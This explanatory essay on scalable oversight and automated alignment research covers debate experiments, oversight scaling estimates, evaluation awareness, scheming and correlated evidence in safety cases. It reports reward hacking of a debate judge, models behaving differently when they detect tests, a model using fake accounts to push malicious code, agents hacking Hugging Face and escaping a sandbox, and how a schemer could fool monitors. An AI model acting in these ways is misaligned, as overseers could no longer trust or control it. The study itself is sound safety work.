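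Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the modest gain of two percentage points. In this experiment, they could see when accuracy peaked and could have stopped training there, but on a task without known answers, nobody would know when to stop. A method that keeps working is therefore more useful than one that briefly works well. When they made the judge weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

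The critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. They could tell that the critic was cheating because they knew which solutions were correct. Developers who trained models to debate alignment proposals might not know which proposals were good, so they might see only that the critic was winning often.

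### When the overseer falls behind

These experiments mostly keep the gap in ability between judge and AI fixed, or vary it a little. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of oversight changes as that gap grows. They used AI models instead of people as overseers. Models of many strengths played four games against each other, in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it.

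From the results, they gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system that chess players use:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This let them estimate how an overseer would do against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

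| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a debater at random. In all four games, the estimates fall further against stronger opponents.

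Developers could have a weak model oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, and so on, instead of having the weak model oversee a much stronger one directly. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether extra steps help depends on whether the overseer or the model it oversees has the advantage when the two are equally able. The estimates already assume the best number of steps.

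Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, and that the overseer is 400 points less able than the model it must oversee. If an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, overseeing the model in one step leaves the ratings level, so the chance of success is 50%. Two steps of 200 points each leave the overseer 200 points ahead at each step, with a 76% chance of winning each and a 58% chance of winning both. If neither side has an advantage between equals, the chance of success is 9% with one step and 6% with two. A long chain of overseers therefore helps only where catching a deception is easier than carrying one out.

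This is a useful way to think about bootstrapping alignment research over several generations of AI, but the numbers are rough. The researchers asked the models to behave deceptively but did not train them to, and most of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Debate had seemed promising in one respect, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were equally difficult throughout, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers.

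### From test questions to alignment proposals

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people with AI help judge real alignment proposals. Chen and colleagues studied automated researchers that produced real proposals, but benchmark scores determined which were best. Some evidence comes from other fields. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked researchers who had written 44 economics meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) to rank three AI reports on their own papers by usefulness. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They concluded that debate probably did not improve the feedback. The researchers were experts and the papers were real, but a report that an expert finds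 useful does not necessarily identify the most serious flaw.

AI help does better when the judge has written criteria to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used a list of legal requirements to review court cases in which the defendant had not responded. An AI assistant that supplied citations made them faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Some parts of an alignment proposal can be checked this way, such as whether an honesty test's questions also appear in the training data, but no such list covers whether the test measures honesty at all.

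Experimenters also have no answer key for that kind of question. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 AI-written research proposals, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best AI judges agreed with the experts' average about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The AI judges are therefore a reasonable substitute for a second expert, but their scores don't give experimenters a correct answer to compare people's judgments with. Researchers who study assisted judges have chosen factual claims, mathematics and code because they can check the answers.

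The judges also differed from the people who would assess alignment research. Most were members of the public, recruited through websites, who spent between a few minutes and 20 minutes on each question. An alignment researcher knows more, so might get more out of a debate, or might gain as little as Jain's practised raters did. These experiments did not test Christiano's view that honest work gains an advantage in long evaluations with well-informed critics, because none of the evaluations were long.

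Another difference is the share of claims that are true. Most debate experiments give the judge one true and one false statement, whereas sound alignment proposals may be much rarer. After a debate, Rahman's judges were right 70% of the time. If they were equally good with true and false claims, they were about 2.3 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. That ratio is respectable when half the claims are true. But if only 1% of alignment proposals were sound, it would have to be about 900 for 90% of the accepted proposals to be sound. Developers would not have to rely on a single judge or debate, though.

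The discouraging results may carry over to alignment review better than the encouraging ones. People leaned on the AI's answer when they were checking facts, researching the law and judging dangerous plans, and there is no obvious reason alignment reviewers would be different. Recchia and colleagues think the problem could be worse for these reviewers, who usually know that the powerful model they are assessing and its developer both say it is aligned, and have seen it perform well at nearly everything else. This could influence their judgment before any debate begins.

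Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would come closer to the real problem. In one, non-experts with AI help would judge research questions that experts can settle, and the experts' verdicts would serve as the answer key. The questions should be matters of judgement, unlike most of those in the existing studies, and some should require the judge to combine several pieces of evidence whose errors are related. The experiment would show which kinds of help work for such questions, but not whether the same help works where experts disagree.

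Their second suggestion avoids that problem by using research finished after the AI's training data ends. The experimenters know the outcome, but the AI can't have read it. For example, testers could give reviewers the 2024 study of models that learned to mislead people, along with its code and an AI assistant trained before anyone criticised the study. They could then count how many reviewers noticed that the training program had cut the texts too short. This would test judges on a real flaw in alignment research, but such cases are scarce and include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

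Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The experimenters would know where every hidden error was and could make as many as they needed. They could also estimate how often reviewers accept bad work, which existing studies measure only for simpler tasks. The results would be informative about automated alignment research only if the hidden errors resembled those an AI makes after training on reviewers' approval, and an AI told to plant errors may choose quite different ones.

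## Trusting the producer when the proposal cannot be judged

If both of Leike's claims about human judgement fail, a judge cannot tell whether a proposal is sound, even with AI help. The remaining reason to accept it is confidence in whoever produced it. People accept most research on this basis. A doctor who prescribes a drug has not repeated the trial, and an engineer who looks up the strength of a steel has not tested it. They believe that the people who did the work were competent and trying to get it right.

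Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of an AI as a generalisation problem. Developers can see how the AI behaves on work they can check, and must predict how it will behave on work they can't.

### What people trust in a colleague

A participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out that human alignment proposals may contain mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected to deceive. This difference matters even if humans and an AI make mistakes equally often. Suppose a group of researchers writes 100 papers, 30 of them flawed, and a reviewer catches four-fifths of the flawed ones. The reviewer rejects 24 papers and accepts 76, of which six (8%) are flawed. Suppose an AI also writes 100 papers, 30 of them flawed, but training on this reviewer's approval has left only the kinds of flaw the reviewer misses. The reviewer accepts all 100, and 30% of them are flawed, so the AI would look like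 the better researcher to anyone comparing acceptance rates.

People also rely on a colleague's track record, and this approach carries over fairly well to AI. Developers can give a model thousands of problems with known answers, run it repeatedly on the same problem and save every intermediate step, which no employer could ask of a scientist. But each new version of a model needs its own track record.

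The evidence researchers use to judge a colleague's motives is less reliable for an AI model. Researchers know from their own experience what it is like to want the right answer, and they can watch a colleague abandon a favourite idea when the data go against it. A model that expresses doubts about its result may have them, or it may have learned that raters like expressions of doubt.

Accountability also differs between scientists and models. A scientist who fakes data can lose their career, and colleagues can still question the work years later. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect makes a model more careful. It would also give a model with aims of its own a reason to hide them.

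### Imitating good researchers

Developers might be able to get an AI with a good researcher's motives by training it to imitate one. In Carlsmith's example, they train an AI on the work of Bob, a top alignment researcher, until it reliably produces what Bob would have produced. People could then trust the AI about as much as they would trust Bob, even on questions they can't judge. Carlsmith thinks this would be a fast path to an alignment MVP if it worked. Like the imitation suggested in the 2022 discussion, this training would not reward the AI for fooling reviewers.

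The copy could pick up the style of Bob's conclusions without the habits that made them reliable, though. Carlsmith assumes that developers can't train on Bob's thoughts, so the AI has to learn from his finished work, which leaves out most of the ideas he rejected and his reasons for rejecting them. There may also be too little of his work to learn from. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether the method would work, but thinks people can investigate it by studying how the AI behaves. For example, developers could leave Bob's latest papers out of the training data, give the AI the questions those papers answered, and compare its answers with his.

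Researchers would also have to agree on who should be Bob. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, suggests that developers instead choose some of the most reasonable people from every ideological background, train AI agents to predict what they would do, and let the agents research and debate a question for a long time. If the agents imitated these people faithfully, trusting the agents would be at least as good as trusting the people.

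A commenter replied that anyone able to make faithful copies of people would already have more or less solved alignment. Most of the difficulty is therefore in making the copies faithful. Companies also follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for results whether or not Bob would have got them that way.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Developers could instead train an AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that its good work carries over to tasks they can't check. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easier to score. The two tasks look similar, and an AI that predicts the results well may have learned a great deal about what makes models behave as they do.

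But the AI has only learned how models behave on those tests. If the tests measure whether a model sounds honest, an AI that predicts every result perfectly has learned what makes a model sound honest. To find out whether its skill extends to the true task, somebody has to judge the experiments it designs. The developers chose the proxy because nobody could do that reliably, so they can't confirm that the training worked.

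Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out of this circle. Researchers could come to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, so that nobody has to check performance on the true task. Or they could get better at judging that performance, perhaps through scalable oversight. If oversight worked but took a lot of resources, developers could still train on the less demanding proxy and use oversight only to confirm that the skill had transferred.

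Carlsmith's plan combines the two by doing the research in a particular order. He would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can check, and then use the automated labour to study how AI systems generalise, test methods of oversight and develop tools for looking inside models. People would rely on AI for the conceptual work only after that.

To test generalisation, researchers could choose two kinds of task with known answers, train an AI on the first, predict how well it will do on the second, and then check the prediction. Automated researchers could do this for hundreds of pairs and learn which features of a pair make a skill transfer. One such test is rarely enough. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a method that worked on mathematics failed on code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version closer to real research, in which experimenters compare training proxies by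 how well the resulting agents do on projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended.

This reduces the circularity but does not fully remove it. Somebody could check the second task in every pair, so applying the lessons to a task that nobody can check requires a further generalisation. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, such as philosophy, because the truth is harder to establish there and experts agree less about what good work is.

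Geologists take a similar step successfully when they test a dating method on rocks whose age they know, then use it on rocks whose age they don't. They trust the new dates partly because the method got the known ages right, but mostly because they understand radioactive decay and know what could disturb it. The success of Carlsmith's plan may therefore depend on whether the experiments show why transfer happens or only produce a list of cases in which it did.

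### Clymer's answer to "garbage in, garbage out"

Clymer was responding to an objection that he calls "garbage in, garbage out" and attributes to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. The objection is that people want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements will learn to repeat their mistakes in a more polished form.

He replies that the people training an AI agent don't need correct beliefs about alignment, as long as they can recognise good ways of improving beliefs. They would give the agent research questions and score how it changes its mind in response to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether to legalise guns. He compares them to sweepers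 in curling, who help a stone along its path but don't carry it to the target.

Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways to form a "parliament" of advisers. To decide a question such as whether to deploy a model, they would ask the advisers to do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and then combine their answers. Clymer doesn't expect the advice to be perfect, but he thinks developers should follow it if it is better than the conclusions they would have reached without it.

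To find out whether it is better, he would withhold everything written after a certain date from the training data. Developers could then see whether the agents forecast later events better than people do, and how many of the alignment results published between 2020 and 2025 the agents could rediscover. This partly addresses the circularity, because it lets people judge hard research with hindsight. But it covers only questions that people have since settled, which excludes much of the conceptual work.

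A test of this kind also shows whether an agent can find the truth, but not whether it will report it. Clymer acknowledges that an agent might learn a great deal about the minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear, because its training rewarded reasoning that looked reasonable to people. His proposal assumes that the agents are not "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as most people do, and that they stay that way as the work gets harder. He suggests that agents could watch one another for signs of change and correct the problem or report it.

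Several commenters doubted that the assumption would hold. One said that critics who call AI research "slop" mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to find subtle problems would find them insofar as people can identify such mistakes, so the reply again depends on the graders' ability to spot them. The same commenter thought that most AI systems would be somewhere between earnest and conniving, with goals that are unclear or depend on their surroundings. Clymer said the same is true of people, yet their institutions have often moved in sensible directions. The commenter was not convinced, because people have long experience of how other people change and almost none of how AI systems do.

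Clymer's comparison with people helps us decide how much reliability to ask for, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI meets that standard. He says developers would first need research good enough to rule out serious misalignment. Another commenter noted that an AI that runs week-long experiments could speed up safety research without having any interesting ideas, and people could keep checking its work. People need the strong assumption about its motives only when they defer to its conclusions.

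### Evidence from the model itself

A model's motives might show in its internal computations, its written reasoning or its behaviour. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about such evidence. It concluded that existing methods mostly work well on today's systems, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. The experts disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and about whether a model trained to be honest and open about its reasoning would remain so in real use.

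Developers already use evidence like this to decide whether to trust a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, knowledge of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. It considers two of these grounds enough to make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. The grounds may share a weakness, because if a misaligned model could pass the tests by recognising them, an earlier one might have done the same. The report acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

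Written reasoning has been one of the most useful kinds of evidence, since a model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make it less useful, solving problems without writing any reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that better base models improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

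UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the institute's tests of unreleased models point the same way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind it, says that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### When the model suspects a test

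Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned. An aligned AI passes every test, while a misaligned one passes half the tests it doesn't recognise. If the misaligned AI recognises none, ten passes reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.01%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it has a 95% chance of passing each test, and ten passes reduce the chance of misalignment only to about 6%. The developers would then need about 135 passes to reach 0.01%. If it recognised every test, no number of passes would help.

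Real models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in a test of whether agents respect warnings. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

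The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they then took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, substantially raised or lowered it.

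The matching of tests to real cases was approximate and there were only six models, but the result makes it hard to interpret an AI researcher's score. A model may score badly because of a misunderstanding, or well because it worked out what the testers wanted. Developers also cannot build one realistic test and keep using it. Infobae reports that OpenAI found a test that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

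During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If they knew, their better behaviour is weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

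Looking inside the model may help to separate them. The online post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who did this found that Claude Mythos had recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. However, researchers who know that a model has noticed a test still do not know what it would have done otherwise. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2.

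### If the AI is scheming

Scheming would undermine all of these grounds for trust. A scheming AI that knew how Bob writes could imitate him wherever people were likely to compare the two, and could do excellent work on tasks that people can check. Experiments on generalisation rely on an AI bringing the same habits to tasks whether or not people can check them, but a schemer would deliberately treat the two kinds differently. One of Clymer's commenters argued that an AI could tell original research apart from work that people know how to evaluate unless developers severely restricted its knowledge, which might make it useless for many kinds of research. Carlsmith adds that a sufficiently capable schemer might manipulate its internal states to mislead the tools that read them.

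The order of steps in Carlsmith's plan creates a further risk, because AI systems would do much of the research on whether to trust AI systems. The programme Bowkis and colleagues describe shares this risk, since it requires that the first generation of agents is not scheming. If people are wrong about that, those agents could bias the assessment of their successors.

Carlsmith thinks this can be avoided. In 2025 he thought current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to do top-level research might be similar if they arrived soon. Scheming requires an AI that understands its own situation, plans its actions and has long-term goals. Alignment research as a whole has a long-term goal, but each AI working on it could have a short, limited task. Some people he has talked to believe that any AI able to do serious science would scheme by default. He doesn't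 try to settle the argument, but he notes that their view implies strong predictions about how much science non-scheming AI systems can do.

If developers can't rule out scheming, Carlsmith's first suggestion is to look for another plan, such as slowing down AI development. As a temporary measure, they might use a possible schemer for research that they can check. They would need evaluation strong enough to catch sabotage, ways to stop the AI from deliberately underperforming, and safeguards against other harm, such as the AI copying itself to outside computers. The aim would be to get enough research from it to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more optimistic about doing this for empirical research than for conceptual research, because people who can't trust the AI have to rely on their own judgement of its work.

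## From evidence to adoption

Judging single proposals is only part of the work. Before developers deploy an AI system, someone has to combine many results into an overall safety assessment, and other people have to believe it or at least act on it. Either step can go wrong even if every individual result is sound.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, an overall safety assessment can be a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), a risk report, a collection of experiments, or the judgement of a single person or AI. It can even be implicit in a survey of a company's research staff. They want any such assessment to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% chance of scheming is actually scheming. If developers plan to use the new system for alignment research, they also need to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research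 well enough to assess the system's successor.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose developers start out thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as to be safe. They run ten studies. A safe model is certain to pass each one, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model had only one chance in 1,024 of doing this, so:

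P(scheming, given ten passes) = (1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, for example that a scheming model would give itself away in its written reasoning. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong, and if it is, a scheming model passes every study. Its chance of passing all ten is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.201

The chance that the model is scheming is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. Even if all ten studies were done correctly, developers who treated each pass as separate evidence would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 170.

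Running more studies of the same kind barely helps. The table gives the chance that a model is scheming after it passes every study. In the last column, half the studies rely on one assumption and half on another, and each assumption has its own 20% chance of being wrong.

| Studies passed | Independent studies | One shared assumption | Two assumptions, half the studies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 29% | 26% |
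| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% | 3.9% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 17% | 3.8% |

Splitting ten studies between two assumptions reduces the risk far more than adding 90 studies that all rest on the same assumption. This matters for automated research because AI agents can easily produce the extra 90 but may base them all on one assumption.

The answer also depends almost entirely on the 20%, which none of the ten studies measures. If the developers thought the assumption had a 5% chance of being wrong, they would estimate the chance of scheming at about 5%. If they thought it had a 50% chance of being wrong, their estimate would be about 33%. Someone has to judge how far to trust the assumption, and experts disagree about fuzzy tasks of this kind.

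Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to three sources. AI agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and whole fields may use the same methods and concepts. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same tool for looking inside a model. Others are hidden, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and study C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Someone who learns that A is wrong learns nothing about B alone or C alone. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent studies would be.

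The connections can also change without warning. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. Researchers might reasonably assume in many studies that current models cannot do this. If the next model could, that would undermine all of those studies at once.

One remedy they consider is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that safety engineers already use to record how the probability of each claim depends on the claims beneath it. Such a network would have shown the shared assumption in the example, but only if somebody had thought to include it. Another remedy is for developers to ask an AI agent to pick the few most important papers, so that people have less to combine. People would then have to trust the agent's choice, and it is hard to check whether it chose well.

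A more unusual idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. Reviewers would have far less to read and might notice an assumption scattered across hundreds of papers. But the score would reward the first agent for preserving the original conclusions, including any that are wrong.

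Carlsmith thinks any adequate safety case for an alignment MVP is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much AI help. If they did need a lot of help, it would have to come from something other than the MVP, since using the MVP to establish its own safety would be circular. His optimism is most plausible when there is little evidence and people already know the assumptions behind it, but automated research tends to produce a lot of evidence.

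### Correcting mistakes after deployment

Most sciences do not need to combine evidence perfectly, because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where testing is harder. A field does not always become more reliable over time. They think alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given moment, and that people might be unable to tell which.

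If alignment researchers cannot find a method that works on the next system, they know it and can wait. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about an alignment programme that produces a convincing assessment with a hidden error, because the developers will then deploy the system with confidence.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows when later correction works. In July, the company said AI agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and built them an "offline world" of saved web pages. On 20 September, a model found a way out through a badly configured network service. The company stopped frontier training, strengthened the barriers and resumed on 1 October.

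OpenAI could correct these failures because people noticed them and could still stop the models. A scheming system would try to avoid being noticed, and a sufficiently capable one might prevent people from stopping it. Learning from failures can therefore improve the assessments, but developers most need an assessment for the failures they could not recover from.

Assessments must be even more reliable when each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If a programme ran for 20 generations and each assessment had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 82% of the time. A single early mistake could also spoil the later assessments.

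### Would anyone adopt a good proposal?

In a 2022 comment, collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike argued that if proposals are no easier to judge than to produce, "we're in pretty big trouble", because people will struggle to convince others that any good human proposal is worth implementing. In that case, people who produce a sound proposal or assessment may know it is sound because they worked through it themselves, but everyone else would need to do about as much work to find out.

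Leike was answering critics who thought that poor judgement was a reason not to let AI do alignment research. If he is right, poor judgement is also a problem for people who want to do the research themselves, because a company's leaders would be no better at judging a researcher's proposal than an AI's.

He considered getting around this by adopting proposals from people who have had many good ideas on other problems, but thought it would run into the same kinds of difficulty. A person's record on problems with checkable answers, like an AI's, is only indirect evidence about the quality of their ideas on a problem without them.

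Wei Dai agreed that proposals were probably no easier to judge than to produce, but expected the opposite result. Drawing on cryptography, he argued that people will by default be too easy to convince because they trust informal arguments too readily.

Dai then supposed that people could learn to distrust their sense of a good argument and keep looking for flaws. Each objection they found could itself be flawed, so they would have to examine the objections too. He asked how they would know when it was safe to stop and "actually hit the run button". His comment therefore describes the danger that people who trust their judgement may act on a bad proposal, and also the danger that people who have learned to distrust it may never have a good reason to stop checking.

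Leike and Dai can both be right, because a judge who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will reject many good ones and accept many bad ones. Suppose 1,000 people each write a proposal, ten of the proposals are sound, and a judge accepts 30% of the sound ones and 25% of the unsound ones. The judge rejects seven of the ten sound proposals, so most people with a good idea fail to persuade the judge, as Leike feared. The judge also accepts about 248 unsound proposals, as Dai feared, and only about 1% of the accepted proposals are sound. Accepting fewer proposals of both kinds would make Leike's problem worse without solving Dai's.

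Which error people make probably depends on what adopting a proposal would require. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to believe that a fast method is good enough and to demand near-certainty before adopting a slow one. Irving expects that methods that work may be several times slower than current ones. If so, the same leaders could be too easily convinced by a fast method and too hard to convince of one that works.

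OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a company will make large sacrifices for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The monitoring OpenAI introduced adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

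The company had changed its mind because its agents had broken into somebody else's systems and early tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Both problems were fairly easy to recognise without following a subtle argument. But researchers who want a company to guard against a failure that has not happened yet have only their argument, and people may be too sceptical or too trusting of it.

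Leike is less optimistic about AI help with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to judge, and he isn't sure that judging it is always easier than producing it. He can easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is persuasive and very difficult to refute, but he thinks it would be much harder to do the same with claims about mathematics, algorithms or data.

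Dai responded by asking Leike how likely he thought it was that training AI to reason about philosophy would work, would clearly fail, or would appear to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. He wanted to know the backup plan for a clear failure, since by then AI systems might match people at everything except philosophy. He also doubted that people could postpone the hard questions. AI systems, or people speaking for them, may soon argue persuasively that AI deserves legal rights, and society will have to respond. Most alignment proposals don't cover these questions, but answering them would take the same ability to resist persuasive but wrong arguments.

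### How often experts agree

Carlsmith reports that experts disagree about alignment research, and not only about individual papers, which suggests that judging it is hard even for them. Some people he has met think conceptual research is almost the only alignment work that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Someone in the first group could regard most of the second group's work as a distraction even if all its results were correct.

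Disagreement tends to be worse where people have fewer ways to check a claim. Carlsmith observes that experts in the empirical sciences reach considerable consensus over time. Consensus is harder to reach in neuroscience, where researchers cannot experiment freely on the brain, and in economics, where they often cannot run controlled experiments. He finds the most widespread and persistent disagreement in fields such as philosophy and politics, where people can only think and argue. By this account, alignment researchers should agree fairly well about experiments but poorly about what they imply for a future system.

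The best measurements of expert agreement come from machine learning, the field that most alignment researchers work in or near. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment that Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence designed when they ran the 2014 NeurIPS conference. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell reviewers that the papers were duplicated, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

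| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 disagreement rate and the 77% agreement that impressed Leike describe the same result. The fourth row is more useful to someone who relies on accepted work. Another committee drawn from the same pool would have rejected half of the papers that one committee accepted. The committees agreed more often about rejections, mostly because they rejected far more papers than they accepted.

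The 23% figure also slightly understates how often the committees disagreed. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count each of these as a case of agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on about 27% of the papers.

Conferences usually let authors answer their reviewers, who then discuss the paper. These exchanges barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so a reader who saw only one committee would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

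The two committees agreed less when they were more selective. They picked 29 and 25 of the papers for oral presentations or the "spotlight" category, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference accepted fewer papers. That is discouraging for alignment, since a judge who wants very few false acceptances has to be highly selective. But the comparison is imperfect, because committees choosing papers to highlight also consider how many people will find them interesting.

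Most of the disagreements between the committees were probably about how good or important a paper was, not whether it was wrong. The organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers that divided the committees, the organisers rejected only four for this reason. In two other cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers eventually accepted both papers. A judge of an alignment proposal mainly wants to know whether it is wrong, and experts may agree more readily on that. However, the experiment could not count the flaws that both committees missed.

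In a survey that the 2021 organisers ran alongside the experiment, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Authors also overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Their median prediction was 70%, but only about a quarter of papers got in. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that measuring the merit of research objectively may be inherently difficult, or even impossible.

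The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of how good a committee is. Suppose that a quarter of the submissions were good enough to accept and that the committees made their mistakes independently. The level of agreement then fits a committee that accepts about 65% of good papers and 8.5% of the others. Such a committee is about eight times as likely to accept a good paper as a bad one. That works well enough at a conference, where about 72% of the accepted papers would be good. If only 1% of submissions were good, as may be true of AI-written alignment proposals, only about 7% of the papers the same committee accepted would be good.

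This estimate is probably generous, because when two committees make the same mistake, their agreement looks like good judgement. Alignment reviewers would have some advantages over conference reviewers, since they could spend weeks instead of a few hours on an important proposal and could ask for more experiments. But these advantages would have to raise the ratio from about eight to about 900 for nine in ten accepted proposals to be sound.

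### When reviewing becomes the scarce resource

Careful review takes people, and the number of papers has grown faster than most conferences can comfortably handle. In 2021, before AI systems could write research papers, NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014, and needed over 9,000 volunteers to review them.

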